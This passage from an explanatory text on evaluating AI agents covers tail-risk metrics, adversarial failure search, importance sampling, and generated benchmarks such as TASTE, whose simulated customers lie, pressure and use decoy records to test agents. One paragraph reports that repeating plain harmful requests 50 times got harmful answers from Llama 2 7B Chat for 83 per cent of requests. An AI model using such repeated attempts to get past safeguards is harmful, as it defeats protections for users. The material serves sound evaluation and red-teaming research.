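4. Run the agent again on the selected levels, and report its average success in the new runs only.

For α = 1, the last step covers 100 levels. Rutherford and colleagues repeated the procedure for a range of α values and for every agent they had trained. In single-agent JaxNav, their robot simulation, they had trained ten agents per method.

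At α = 100 per cent, the average over all levels, every training method in JaxNav performed about equally well. As α fell, their results diverged, and agents trained by Sampling for Learnability outperformed all others except the oracle's over a wide range of α. In Minigrid, a grid maze, most methods performed about equally well on the hand-designed levels, but Sampling for Learnability was again clearly ahead on the worst random levels.

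Two agents can easily have the same average score but very different scores on their hardest levels. An agent that loses every run on 2 per cent of levels and wins every run on the rest averages 0.98, and so does an agent that wins 98 per cent of its runs on every level. On each agent's worst 1 per cent of levels, the first scores 0 and the second scores 0.98.

The tail adds more to the ordinary results in some environments than in others. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) applied the protocol to a new training method in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*. In Minigrid, the version of their method that used exact regret beat every other method by a wide margin in the tail. In XLand-Minigrid and Craftax, which are more complex, the tail results roughly matched the ordinary ones. Monette and colleagues left out single-agent JaxNav because its results were highly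 saturated.

The hardest levels can also be so hard that they don't distinguish between methods. Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, compared fourteen training methods on five simulated four-legged robots walking over generated terrain. For three of the robots, no method succeeded more than 5 per cent of the time on terrain of full difficulty. Success on the worst quarter of those levels can't average more than that, so every method would score close to zero there. They took their main results from terrain at a quarter of full difficulty instead.

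A poor tail score may also reflect what an agent had the chance to practise. In *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025), agents trained on random pairings of a level and a task. When the two were drawn independently, only 2.7 per cent of the pairs were solvable, and agents trained on purely random pairs did far worse than agents whose training favoured high-regret pairs. When tasks were chosen to suit the level, the solvable share rose to 83.4 per cent and the randomly trained agents caught up, both in CVaR and on hand-designed tests. Their earlier failures therefore seem to have come from a lack of useful practice, which better training could remedy.

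### Why the selected levels need fresh runs

Suppose an agent has a true success rate of 0.8 on every one of 10,000 levels. The levels are equally hard, so its success rate on the worst 1 per cent should also be 0.8. But after ten runs on each level, luck alone will leave some levels with only three or four wins, and the 100 levels with the fewest wins will have an average success rate of about 0.43. If the agent plays those 100 levels again, the average will return to about 0.8.

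This is regression to the mean. A level gets into the bottom 1 per cent partly because it is hard and partly because the agent was unlucky there, and the bad luck doesn't carry over to new runs. A tester who relied on the original runs would report a serious weakness that the agent doesn't have. The error is larger when there are fewer runs per level. Gilewicz and colleagues simulated four runs on each of 2,000 levels with a true success rate of 0.5, and the worst quarter had an observed success rate of 0.19.

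They avoid the error by splitting the runs on each level into two passes of four. They select the worst levels on one pass and score them on the other, then swap the passes. This technique, called cross-fitting, needs no extra runs after the selection.

The error is largest when a generator keeps a task after a single failure. If the target has an 80 per cent chance of passing each task, it fails about a fifth of them on the first attempt, and the generator keeps those. The target's recorded score on the kept tasks is zero, but it would score about 80 per cent on a second attempt.

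Fresh runs remove this error but leave another in the opposite direction. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 levels are truly harder, with a success rate of 0.5, and the rest stay at 0.8. The correct average for the worst 1 per cent is 0.50. Among the 100 levels with the lowest scores after ten runs each, about 37 are truly hard, and the other 63 are ordinary levels on which the agent was unlucky. The original runs on these 100 levels average about 0.37, which is too low. Fresh runs raise the average to about 0.69, overshooting the correct value because most of the hard levels were not selected.

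More runs in the first pass would fix this. With 100 runs per level, the hard and ordinary levels would barely overlap, and the fresh runs would average close to 0.50. Repeating the final step more often would not help, because it would only give a more precise average for the wrong levels. Rutherford and colleagues' fresh runs may therefore make agents look somewhat more robust than they are, especially when truly hard levels are rare.

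None of this arises if the agent and the level are both deterministic, because every run then gives the same result. But language-model agents usually sample their words at random, and so do the models that simulate their customers.

Estimating performance on a small tail also requires many levels. Curi and colleagues prove a bound on the error of an estimated CVaR that grows in proportion to 1/α, where α is the fraction of cases in the tail. With 10,000 cases and 95 per cent confidence, the bound is about 0.02 for the overall average, 0.19 for the worst 10 per cent, and 1.9 for the worst 1 per cent. The last figure is uninformative for a rate, which must lie between 0 and 1. Actual errors are usually much smaller than the bound, but a benchmark of 278 tasks has fewer than three tasks in its worst 1 per cent.

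### Each agent's worst levels, or the same levels for all

Rutherford and colleagues' protocol tests each agent on its own worst levels. This is the right way to measure how badly each agent does where it is weakest, because no agent can benefit from the tester looking for its weaknesses in the wrong place. But it can't show which agent does better on a given task, since two agents may have no test level in common.

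Suppose agents A and B each win half their runs on 100 levels and 95 per cent of their runs elsewhere, but they share no weak levels. On their own worst levels both score 0.50, which correctly shows they are equally robust. On A's worst levels, A scores 0.50 and B scores 0.95, and on B's worst levels the scores are reversed. Testing both agents on the same levels is therefore fair only if the tester chose those levels without favouring either agent's failures, for instance at random.

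Rutherford and colleagues also compared methods on all 10,000 shared levels. For each level, they averaged the success rate of each method's agents, then counted the levels that one method's agents solved more often than another's. Agents from every method solved many of the levels. Among the rest, agents trained with Sampling for Learnability more often had the higher success rate in JaxNav, but had only a slight advantage in Minigrid.

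Differences due to chance can look important in such a comparison. Gilewicz and colleagues pool 40 runs per method on each level and calculate that the measured success rates of two identical agents, each with a true rate of 0.5, would differ by about 9 percentage points on a typical level. An average gap of that size between two methods would therefore not be evidence that they have different strengths.

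A shared set of levels can compare methods only on the kind of level it contains. Gilewicz and colleagues tested their robots on random terrain, which mixes slopes, stairs, gaps and blocks, and on structured courses, such as plain stairs or a row of trenches. No method had trained on the structured courses. For three of the five robots, the best method on random terrain was not the best on the structured courses. With the Barkour robot, two methods succeeded on 59 and 60 per cent of random levels but on 30 and 43 per cent of structured ones. A version of Sampling for Learnability succeeded on 31 per cent of random levels and 45 per cent of structured ones, which was the highest score on those courses.

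The tail of the random terrain would not have revealed this. For every robot but one, the leading methods on the hardest quarter of that terrain were all or some of those that led on the whole set. CVaR only reweights levels that the distribution already contains, so it can't reflect performance on terrain that the distribution never produces, however small α is.

### Searching for failures

Random testing is a slow way to find rare failures. An agent that fails once in 110,000 runs has a 63 per cent chance of passing 50,000 random tests in a row. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) was an early paper to evaluate agents with adversarial search, which others had used to train them. It separates two easily confused problems: failure search, which means finding any situation in which the agent fails, and risk estimation, which means finding out how often it fails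 in ordinary use.

The experiments used two simulators. In one, an agent drives a car around a randomly generated track and fails if it hits a wall. In the other, an agent controls a humanoid body that starts in a random standing position, and it fails if the body falls over. The search chooses only the starting conditions (the shape of the track or the position of the body), and only from those that could occur in ordinary use.

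Uesato and colleagues guided the search with a neural network trained to predict the probability of failure from each start. The finished agents failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so the network learned from the failures of earlier, less capable versions of the same agents. The search drew a batch of random starts, ran the finished agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. The table gives the median over five agents in each simulator.

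| Simulator | Runs to a failure, random testing | Runs to a failure, learned search | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

Random testing would have needed more than 300,000 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of finding even one failure in the humanoid, which is more runs than the agent's whole training had used. The predictor took 70 minutes of computing time to train and cut the median search from 77 hours to 6 minutes.

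The humanoid falls in about 0.0009 per cent of ordinary runs. Because of the search, it failed after 33 runs, so that result can't be read as a failure rate of about 3 per cent. Uesato and colleagues point out that if the tester knew the true risk of every start, the quickest search would repeat the riskiest one until the agent failed. Such a search wouldn't show how many other dangerous starts exist or how often any of them occurs.

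A search that finds no failures is equally hard to interpret. Uesato and colleagues also replayed the starts from which each agent had failed during training. This usually beat random testing on the humanoid, but one agent never fell in the replays. It had learned to handle those starts but still fell from others.

Repeated attempts can inflate a failure rate even without a clever search. Stanford AIMS Lab discusses this problem in tests of whether people can get a language model to produce harmful answers. If a prompt works with probability p on one attempt, the chance that it works at least once in K attempts is

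1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 0.01, the chance of at least one success in K = 392 attempts is about 98 per cent. The textbook cites Chouldechova and colleagues, who found that repeating plain harmful requests 50 times, with the model's randomness turned up, succeeded for 83 per cent of requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, which was competitive with sophisticated attacks. A rate counted over many attempts therefore can't be compared with a rate from single attempts. Two rates are comparable only if they use the same counting rule, the same distribution of requests and the same definition of success.

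### From chosen failures back to a failure rate

A tester who chooses risky situations can still recover the ordinary failure rate if they know how much more often they chose each situation than it would normally occur. Suppose 1 per cent of tracks are dangerous, and a car crashes on 10 per cent of its runs on dangerous tracks and 0.1 per cent of its runs on other tracks. Its overall crash rate is then about 0.2 per cent. If half the test runs are on dangerous tracks, the car will crash on about 5 per cent of all test runs, which is about 25 times its ordinary rate.

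To correct this, the tester multiplies each crash by a weight, which is the track's normal share divided by its share of the test. The weight is 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 for dangerous tracks and 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 for the others. The weighted rate is

0.5 × 0.10 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.001 × 1.98 ≈ 0.002,

which is the true 0.2 per cent. In general, if ordinary use produces situation x with probability p(x) and the tester chooses it with probability q(x), the estimate from n runs is

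(1/n) Σ_t c_t · p(x_t)/q(x_t),

where c_t is 1 if run t fails and 0 otherwise. Statisticians call this importance sampling. The estimate is correct on average if q(x) is above zero wherever the agent could fail in ordinary use.

Uesato and colleagues sampled starting conditions in proportion to p(x) multiplied by the square root of the predicted risk, which would give the most precise estimate if the predictions were perfect. They aimed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95 per cent confidence. This took 750 runs for the driving agent, compared with 11,000 under random testing, and 15,000 runs for the humanoid, compared with 510,000.

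The reweighted estimates were also useful for choosing between agents. Of 50 versions of the humanoid agent saved during training, 36 never failed under random testing, so random testing could not rank those 36. Selecting by the reweighted estimates gave a version more than three times as reliable as one picked at random from the 36.

An inaccurate predictor can make a single estimate misleading, even though the estimates are still right on average. If the predictor assigns a very low risk to a dangerous start, the tester will rarely choose that start, and the few failures found there will have enormous weights. A limited test will usually miss those failures altogether, so its estimate will be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest running a random test alongside as a safeguard, which at worst requires twice as much testing as random testing alone.

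For most environments written by language models, the inputs to this calculation are unknown. The weight for Liam Cohen's task would be the share of real airline customers who resemble him, divided by the chance that the generator writes such a customer. Nobody has measured the share. The chance can't be calculated either, even though a language model assigns a probability to every text it writes. The calculation would have to include every possible wording of Liam's description. It would also have to account for the second model that rewrote the description and the third that had to complete his task before it entered the test. ACCEL, which builds hard levels through repeated small edits, has a similar problem, because many chains of edits can lead to the same level.

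Reweighting remains possible if a generator starts from a known pool and keeps a record of what it discards. Suppose it draws 1,000 tasks at random, tries them on a target model, discards the 900 that the target passes and keeps the 100 that it fails. The target's failure rate on the original tasks is 10 per cent. A new model might then fail 40 of the 100 tasks kept, but the tester can't infer its overall failure rate from those alone, since it may also fail tasks that the target passed. If the tester runs it on 90 of the discarded tasks, chosen at random, and it fails 9, it would probably fail about 90 of all 900. Its estimated failure rate on the original tasks is therefore (40 + 90)/1,000, or 13 per cent, compared with 40 per cent on the hard tasks alone. The tester couldn't make this correction without the discarded tasks or a record of them.

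### Which claims a finite test can support

Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, ask which claims about a family of tasks a tester could ever establish from a limited number of them. They define a capability as a summary of a model's results over the entire family, such as its average error or its error in the worst environment. They assume that the tester knows exactly what the family contains, but most users of generated tests don't.

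The easiest claim to support is one about a model's average success rate over a single known distribution of tasks. By a standard bound, about 740 tasks drawn at random from that distribution are enough to estimate the rate to within 5 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. This holds for any model and any number of possible tasks.

The number of runs needed to estimate an average for each of m environments depends on how much the environments overlap. If they have nothing in common, the number must grow in proportion to m, because results from one give no information about another. Wu and colleagues show that estimating only the worst of the m averages takes no fewer runs, since any of the environments might be the worst.

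When the environments do overlap, one set of runs can serve them all through reweighting. The number of runs needed for an error of at most ε, with probability 1 − δ, is then at most of the order of

(1 + V) · log(m/δ) / ε².

Here V measures how much the environments differ from the single distribution that best covers them all. Suppose 100 airlines each serve a different half of the same list of customer types, and each airline's types are equally common among its customers. A tester can draw customers evenly from the whole list and give each one a weight of 2 for the airlines that serve that type and 0 for the others. V is then at most 1, and the amount of testing needed grows with the logarithm of the number of airlines.

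Claims that a model never fails, or fails on no more than a few inputs, are much harder to support. For example, suppose a task has 2⁴⁰ possible inputs, about a trillion. One model is always correct, and another is wrong only on a block of 2,001 consecutive inputs at an unknown position. A tester who tries 100 million inputs has at most an 18 per cent chance of hitting the block. If the tester misses it, the two models give identical results. Wu and colleagues prove a general version of this argument for Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. Their theorem covers testers who choose each input based on earlier answers, so it also applies to an adversarial generator that sees only the model's outputs.

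The theorem no longer applies if the tester knows something about how the model's errors are distributed. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which report whether the number of ones among certain chosen digits is odd or even. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a few random tests will almost certainly expose a wrong one. Uesato and colleagues relied on a weaker assumption of the same kind, that a finished agent fails in situations similar to those in which its earlier versions failed. This assumption held well enough in both of their simulators, but they acknowledge that their search would not work on an agent whose failures looked nothing like those of its earlier versions.

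## Hard tasks written by language models and the ability they test

A score can describe performance on a set of tasks exactly without showing which ability the tasks require. The second premise behind a capability claim is that the tasks are hard because they require the ability the test is meant to measure. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) states half of this condition as protocol validity, which requires that an agent can't earn the score without the intended capability. For a hard test, it must also be true that an agent with the capability should pass.

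### How TASTE builds a task

Keren and colleagues created their airline tasks with TASTE (Task Synthesis from Tool Sequence Evolution), which starts with a sequence of tool calls and then builds a story that requires them. Most people who write tests for customer-service agents start with the story, such as a customer who wants to cancel a trip, and then work out which tool calls it requires.

The sequences have to make sense. An agent might look up a reservation and then cancel it, but it wouldn't change a reservation that it had already cancelled. When Keren and colleagues picked airline tools at random, a language model acting as judge accepted only 6.7 per cent of the sequences. TASTE therefore picks each tool according to the two before it. It keeps one table of counts from sequences that the judge accepted and another from sequences that it rejected. The probability of choosing tool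 t after context c is proportional to

( S⁺(t | c) / S⁻(t | c) )^T,

where S⁺ and S⁻ are the smoothed frequencies of t after c in the two tables, and T controls how strongly the sampler favours tools with a high ratio. After 3,000 rounds of sampling and judging, the judge accepted 86.7 per cent of the sequences.

TASTE then draws 2,000 different sequences and selects a varied subset. It measures the distance between two sequences by the edits needed to turn one into the other, and swaps between similar tools count for less. Replacing a search for direct flights with a search for one-stop flights adds 0.33 to the distance, while replacing a look-up with a change to the database adds 1. A clustering algorithm groups nearby sequences and keeps the most central one in each group. The number of groups matches the original benchmark, with 50 for the airline, 114 for an online shop and 114 for a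 telecom company.

Gemini 3 Flash next writes a base task for each sequence, in which a cooperative customer spells out every request. It also writes the database records that the calls need. Each task must pass several automatic checks, including an attempt by a helper agent given partial hints.

Gemini 3 Pro then makes the task harder. It plans at least one trap for every call that changes the database, adds decoy records, and rewrites the customer to exploit them. It works from a catalogue of seven patterns:

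- demanding something that the rules forbid
- giving wrong details for a legitimate request
- lying about a fact that the database records
- describing a decoy record that resembles the right one
- applying more pressure after each refusal
- withholding information until the agent asks
- requesting an extra, forbidden action after a legitimate one

The reference tool calls stay fixed. The customer may resist for several exchanges but must eventually accept the correct answer, so an agent that verifies every claim can still finish the task. If a hardened task keeps failing the checks, TASTE tries a milder rewrite and, if that also fails, keeps the base task. Some tasks in the finished benchmark may therefore be no harder than their base versions. Sampling and clustering cost about $10 per domain, and the remaining steps cost about $2.50 per task.

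In TASTE, "adversarial" mainly describes the customer. Unlike PAIRED's generator, which learns from the agents' scores, the model that hardens an airline task follows a catalogue and never receives a tested agent's score. The helper agent is a little like PAIRED's antagonist, since it shows that an agent can complete the task. But its result is a pass mark, and TASTE doesn't try to maximise regret.

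### What the drop in scores measures

Keren and colleagues' headline result is that Gemini 3 Flash scores 0.82–0.94 on the original tasks but 0.28–0.61 on the generated ones. The higher range counts single attempts, whereas the 0.28 is the share of airline tasks that the model passed on all three attempts. On single attempts, the range for the generated tasks is 0.44–0.61. Both ranges leave out the lower airline scores that the model got when Gemini 3 Flash also played the customer.

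The drop is large either way, but it has at least two possible causes. The generated tasks have more difficult customers, and they also have longer solutions. The reference solutions average 2.8 tool calls on the original airline tasks and 11.4 on the generated ones. On the shop tasks, they average 4.8 and 10.7. An agent that handled every customer well but lost track of its progress in long tasks would also score lower on the generated tasks.

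The base and hardened tasks have the same reference calls, yet success rates on the airline and shop tasks fell by 36 to 55 per cent when Gemini 3 hardened them. Much of the difficulty must therefore come from the rewrite rather than from the number of steps.

Tasks can be made harder without changing how a simulated customer behaves. The AppWorld tasks have no simulated customer, yet four agents completed 84 to 86 per cent of 50 base tasks and only 50 to 60 per cent of the hardened versions, in a single run each.

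Keren and colleagues also split their tasks by structure. Success was 13 to 20 percentage points lower on tasks with long reference sequences than on those with short ones. In the airline and the shop, it was 16 to 31 points lower on tasks with many database changes than on tasks that were mostly look-ups. Poor planning could explain these gaps, but so could the number of traps, which rises with task length. The instructions for hardening specify two or three traps in a task of three to five calls, and five to seven in a task of 11 or more. An agent that plans perfectly but gives in to pressure would therefore also do worse on the longer tasks.

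Some of the difficulty comes from the model that plays the customer, so the score doesn't measure the agent alone. When GPT-5.2 replaced Gemini 3 Flash as the customer, Gemini 3 Flash's score as the agent on the generated airline tasks rose from 0.34 to 0.56, though the tasks, tools and rules stayed the same. Keren and colleagues report no error bars, so the exact size of the change is uncertain.

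### Changing one thing at a time

A matched pair is two versions of a task that differ in only one respect, so that a difference in success has one cause. The easy and hard versions of Liam Cohen's task are only loosely matched, because the rewrite changed several things at once. To find out which change mattered, a tester could start with the easy version and make one change at a time.

| Change to the easy version | What a drop in success would suggest |
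|---|---|
| Liam withholds his booking numbers | The agent doesn't look up facts it needs |
| His profile contains a second New York booking | The agent confuses similar records |
| He demands $150 instead of $50 | The agent gives in to improper requests |
| He doesn't name the flights he wants | The agent chooses badly, or has to guess |

Even this design can mislead, because the changes interact. The second New York booking won't confuse an agent that already has the right booking number, and withholding the number matters little if Liam has only one New York booking. An agent might succeed 90 per cent of the time with either change alone and 40 per cent with both. Adding one change at a time to the easy version would then show no difficulty, and removing either one from the hard version would make that change seem responsible for all of it. The tester has to run all four combinations to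 see that the difficulty comes from having both.

A matched pair also can't show whether an agent that fails without a piece of information lacks ability. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance or Incompetence?*, studied this with 15 professional tasks that depend on private conventions, such as using 235 rather than 240 as the baseline for a calculation. Their agent, Claude Opus 4.8 running in Claude Code, received the same instructions with and without a document of a few kilobytes that contained the conventions. It passed 68 per cent of 75 runs with the document and none of 75 without it. When given a document with plausible but wrong conventions on one task, the agent failed all five runs.

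A tester who saw only the runs without the document would have reported complete failure at tasks that the agent could usually do with it. The 32 per cent of runs that failed even with the document are better evidence of a missing ability, but the experiment doesn't show which one, since the agent also had to find the document and apply it correctly. The 0 per cent success rate without the document also partly reflects limited ability, because some of the documents supplied code for algorithms that are hard to write from scratch, and a more capable agent could have written that code itself.

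### Removing the obstacle

*DetourBench* (2026) has agents search through linked records in environments small enough for a program to calculate the shortest route to the answer. One experiment used 40 problems that required legal provisions as they stood at a particular time, which the agent could see in a special view. Each problem had two versions, one with an opening sentence that mentioned this view and one without it. The view was available in both.

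Four models attempted both versions of every problem three times, for 960 runs in total. Omitting the sentence reduced use of the view by 63 percentage points and cut average success from about 81 to 40 per cent. Most of the second version's difficulty therefore lies in noticing a resource that nobody has mentioned. Failing to notice it is a real weakness in an agent, but describing the test as a measure of legal research would mislead readers about why the models failed.

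The agents lacked information in both experiments, and we can't tell from the size of the drop whether they were at fault. That depends on whether they could have obtained the information by permitted means. DetourBench's agents could have found the view, but Tian and colleagues' agent had no way to learn that the company used 235. Liam's task may contain both kinds of gap. His booking numbers are in his profile, so an agent should find them, but the missing flight numbers may be impossible to work out.

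Pairs that differ in only one respect are hard to build, even deliberately. DetourBench compared the two versions of each pair and rejected any pair that differed in more than the intended cue. Of the 227 pairs audited, 144 failed, including all 142 pairs of two kinds. A TASTE rewrite would fail this audit because it replaces the customer's whole script.

The developers also tested their 25 longer tasks by deleting each of the 314 points on the shortest routes in turn and recalculating the solution. In 309 cases the goal became unreachable. Agents have to visit those points, but only because the environment blocks the final step until they do, so the result doesn't show that the information there matters to the decision. To test this, the developers also edited the content of four tasks. In a customs case, changing the date of entry raised the correct duty from 5.3 to 20 per cent, and replacing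 all 12 distractor records left the answer unchanged.

The customs edits show that the distractors are irrelevant to the answer, but not that they make the task hard. Testing that would require running agents with and without the distractors. Many TASTE tasks would be easy to test the same way, by deleting only the decoy booking and running the agents again. If their scores don't improve, the decoy did not cause their failures.

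A step limit can also be an obstacle. DetourBench allows agents one and a half times the minimum number of steps. Five models failed 99 of their 375 runs on the longer tasks, running out of steps in 95 of them. The failed runs ended a median of three steps from the goal. Many might have succeeded with a looser limit, but the developers didn't vary it. These failures are good evidence that the agents searched inefficiently, but weak evidence that they couldn't solve the problems.

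### Freezing the test

Developers who keep adjusting a test after seeing the results can end up with tasks that fit a particular set of models. DetourBench's developers used pilot runs to find broken environments, shortcuts and ambiguous prompts. Each repair created a new version of the task and invalidated earlier runs. The developers then froze the environments, prompts, grader and step limits. They also recorded a cryptographic hash for each environment and its calculated solution, so that any later change could be detected.

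Freezing the tasks doesn't undo earlier selection, and the developers acknowledge that the frozen set is not an untouched test. Model behaviour influenced how they wrote eight of the first 20 tasks. They kept a task only if the models differed in success or efficiency, and replaced two that did not separate them. The runs on these 20 tasks took place from 27 to 29 August 2026, and the developers froze the set on 28 August, so some of the reported scores probably come from runs that helped to select the tasks. If so, luck may have exaggerated the differences between models. Fresh runs on the frozen tasks would remove this error, as they do for an agent's worst mazes.

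### New games and trained opponents

A generator can also invent a whole environment, but then there is no easier version to compare it with. In *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o1 write the rules and code for 1,000 two-player games, at a cost of $1,162. Their benchmark, gg-bench, is meant to test general reasoning on games that models are unlikely to have seen in training. For each game, they trained an opponent through a million steps of self-play and saved it at four stages. The opponent simulates 100 continuations before each move.

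Four filters reduced the 1,000 games to 126:

1. A keyword filter removed games whose number of possible moves grows exponentially, such as word games.
2. An execution filter removed games whose code crashed or produced output of the wrong form.
3. A trial with GPT-4o-mini removed games that took more than 100 moves or 1.5 hours, or that raised errors more than 20 per cent of the time.
4. The saved versions of each opponent played one another, with six matches per pair. A game survived only if one version beat another in more than 80 per cent of their matches, and the losing version became the opponent for the language models.

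The last filter is meant to show that each opponent can be beaten, and the winning versions beat the chosen opponents 91 per cent of the time on average. But six matches per pair are too few to rule out luck. In a game decided entirely by chance, with no draws, a pair has a 22 per cent chance of finishing 5–1 or 6–0. Four saved versions make six pairs, so there is a 77 per cent chance that at least one pair finishes that way and the game passes the filter. If the 91 per cent comes from the same matches used to choose the opponents, that selection has inflated it.

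Each language model played 30 matches of every game. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two other models that don't reason before answering won between 7 and 10 per cent of their matches. The reasoning models o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and o1 won between 31 and 36 per cent. Verma and colleagues attribute the low scores to poor planning over several turns and trouble applying the rules to new positions. In one match, o1 lost after an exchange of pieces left its side undefended.

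The two groups differ in more than planning. The models without reasoning replied with only a number, their chosen move, so they could not work anything out in writing. This format may explain part of the gap, and running GPT-4o with and without written reasoning would show how much. The opponents had also trained on each game for hundreds of thousands of steps, while the language models had only the rules, so the language models may have lost because of inexperience rather than poor reasoning.

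Verma and colleagues tested no models released after early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems. More recently, the research organisation Epoch AI tested models on Earthborne Rangers, a game designed by people, and found that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 outscored GPT-5 and Opus 4.1. The newer models started from a higher level, but Epoch AI saw no evidence that they had become better at learning during play. A win rate on gg-bench doesn't distinguish a higher starting level from better learning, because the models see only the rules and the current position, with no record of earlier matches.

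### Coverage as a separate goal

The filters also changed what gg-bench tests. Games about choosing and manipulating numbers made up 20 per cent of the original 1,000 and 37 per cent of the final 126, while combat games fell from 31 to 9 per cent. Verma and colleagues suggest that number games are easier to program and that combat games' winning conditions are harder to specify. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that language models have much more trouble writing correct games when players have hidden information. A benchmark of "general" reasoning can therefore end up testing reasoning about whatever its generator can program. When Verma and colleagues used GPT-4o as the generator, only 10 of 1,000 games passed the filters, and eight of those were nearly identical to noughts and crosses.

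Keren and colleagues treat coverage, meaning how much of the relevant range of tasks a test includes, as a goal alongside validity and difficulty. The argument for this is strongest when a generator looks for failures. Suppose it finds that decoy bookings make agents fail, and writes 100 tasks that each depend on a decoy. The tasks may all be valid and hard, but they test the same weakness. An agent that falls for decoys will score close to zero, and one that doesn't may score close to 100 per cent, even if they are equally good at everything else.

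Generating more tasks doesn't guarantee variety. An early version of DetourBench's generator produced 40 items from eight random seeds, but they contained only five distinct problems. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) finds that methods for checking correctness are well established, while diversity, complexity and realism have received much less study.

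Keren and colleagues measure coverage by the sequences of tools in the reference solutions. The 50 original airline tasks use only 30 different sequences, which contain 24 different runs of three consecutive calls. The 50 generated tasks each use a different sequence, and together they contain 333 different runs. Some of this increase occurs because longer sequences contain more runs, so Keren and colleagues asked GPT-6 Luna to write 100 sequences directly and compared them with 100 TASTE samples of the same lengths. TASTE produced 68 different sequences to Luna's 56 and repeated combinations of tools much less, but Luna used the individual tools slightly more evenly. They didn't check whether these sequences were plausible, and a sampler can always increase variety by producing implausible ones.

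A varied reference solution doesn't necessarily make an agent do varied things. In one base task for the shop, the customer, Alice Vance, asks for the list of product categories three times, the last time claiming she closed it by accident. Each request corresponds to a tool call in the reference solution. But looking up the list doesn't change the database, so an agent can answer from memory and still pass. Keren and colleagues partly address this concern by examining successful runs. In the shortest successful run for each airline task, the number of different three-call sequences rose from 56 on the original tasks to 322 on the generated ones, so the agents did follow more varied paths.

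TASTE gives each cluster of tool sequences one task, however common or rare those sequences would be in practice. This helps find weaknesses across the whole range, but the resulting mix of sequences isn't the one real customers would produce.

The coverage measures also count only tool sequences, which hardening leaves unchanged, so they don't measure how varied the traps are. The instructions for hardening recommend lying about facts and withholding information throughout the conversation, and all three published examples use both. Liam withholds his booking numbers and claims a false membership level. Alice withholds her apartment number and claims to have a PayPal account on file. Ido Levy, a telecom customer, withholds his phone number and says he has already paid his bill. If most of the 278 tasks use these two tricks, an agent that handles them badly could fail across every kind of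 tool sequence. Reporting success separately for each pattern in the catalogue would show whether a score of 0.34 reflects many weaknesses or only one or two.

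## Telling hard environments from impossible ones

A failure counts against an agent only if success was possible. That success was possible is the third premise behind a capability claim, and a success rate of zero can't establish it. In *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026) compare two tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of jobs that agents carry out at a command line. Agents failed a task called iron-codex in all 33 ordinary runs and one called pipeline-tied-weights in all 18. The reference solution for iron-codex works, and the failed runs used a median of about 275,000 tokens (short units of text). On pipeline-tied-weights, the infrastructure broke down every time before an agent had done any substantive work, so only the iron-codex score gives reason to doubt the agents.

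If each run of iron-codex had a 5 per cent chance of success, 33 failures in a row would still happen 18 per cent of the time. Thousands of further runs could rule out a chance that small, but they wouldn't show whether the task is impossible or just beyond today's models.

Keeping only the tasks that a model fails raises the proportion that are impossible. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 tasks, of which 50 are impossible, 100 are solvable but beyond the target model, and 850 are within its reach. Keeping only the failures leaves 150 tasks, and a third of them are impossible, compared with a twentieth of the original batch. If a later model solves 80 of the 100 hard tasks, repeating the selection leaves 70 tasks, of which 71 per cent are impossible. As models improve, impossible tasks make up a growing share of their failures.

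The direct way to show that a task is solvable is to solve it. A *solvability witness* is a recorded run that completes the task by permitted means. In symbols, it is a sequence of permitted actions a₁, …, a_H that leads from the starting state s₀ to a state that the grader v accepts:

s_k = T(s_{k−1}, a_k) for k = 1, …, H, and v(s_H) = 1,

where T gives the state that follows each action. A single witness proves that the task is solvable. Proving that it is impossible is harder, because that means ruling out every sequence.

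### Searching every path

Exhaustive search is the strongest check because it can also prove that no solution exists. In a grid maze with 169 free tiles, a program can mark every tile reachable from the agent's position until it finds the goal or runs out of new tiles. The result doesn't depend on how well any person or agent solves mazes. But because the program uses the whole map, it would not detect the problem with the two T-mazes that look identical to the agent.

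*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar search to 500 websites written by a language model, including shops, banks and health services. The search starts from a task's initial state, tries the available actions, records each new state, and stops when it completes the task or reaches a step limit. Failing to find a solution is weaker evidence that the task is impossible here than in a maze, because a solution may exist beyond the step limit.

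On the original sites, the search found solutions for only 48.6 per cent of the tasks. One task was to buy a wireless mouse for under $30. The mouse cost $24.99 on one page and $34.99 on another. The pages looked plausible, but no agent could have completed the purchase, because the "Add to cart" button changed the page without changing the cart and no button could place the order.

Zhang and colleagues' system repairs such faults instead of discarding the tasks, and after repair the search found solutions for 94.8 per cent. They also audited the results, because the repair process had used the same kind of search to decide when to stop. For each method of checking and repair, they sampled 720 tasks, ran a second search that explored actions in a different order, and replayed 240 of the tasks themselves. They counted a task as wrongly marked feasible if the original check accepted it but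 both the second search and the replay rejected it.

| Method of checking and repair | Marked feasible | Wrongly marked feasible | Completed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6% | 12.4% | 36.9% |
| Fixed rules | 53.2% | 10.7% | 27.2% |
| One language model | 70.4% | 6.8% | 54.3% |
| Majority vote of five model outputs | 79.6% | 5.2% | 69.1% |
| General multi-agent system | 88.7% | 3.9% | 89.2% |
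| Full system | 94.8% | 2.3% | 91.4% |

The fall from 12.4 to 2.3 per cent is large, but the final figure is probably too low because a task counted only if it failed both parts of the audit. If the rate covers only the 240 replayed tasks, it represents five or six tasks, and sampling error alone would be about 2 percentage points either way.

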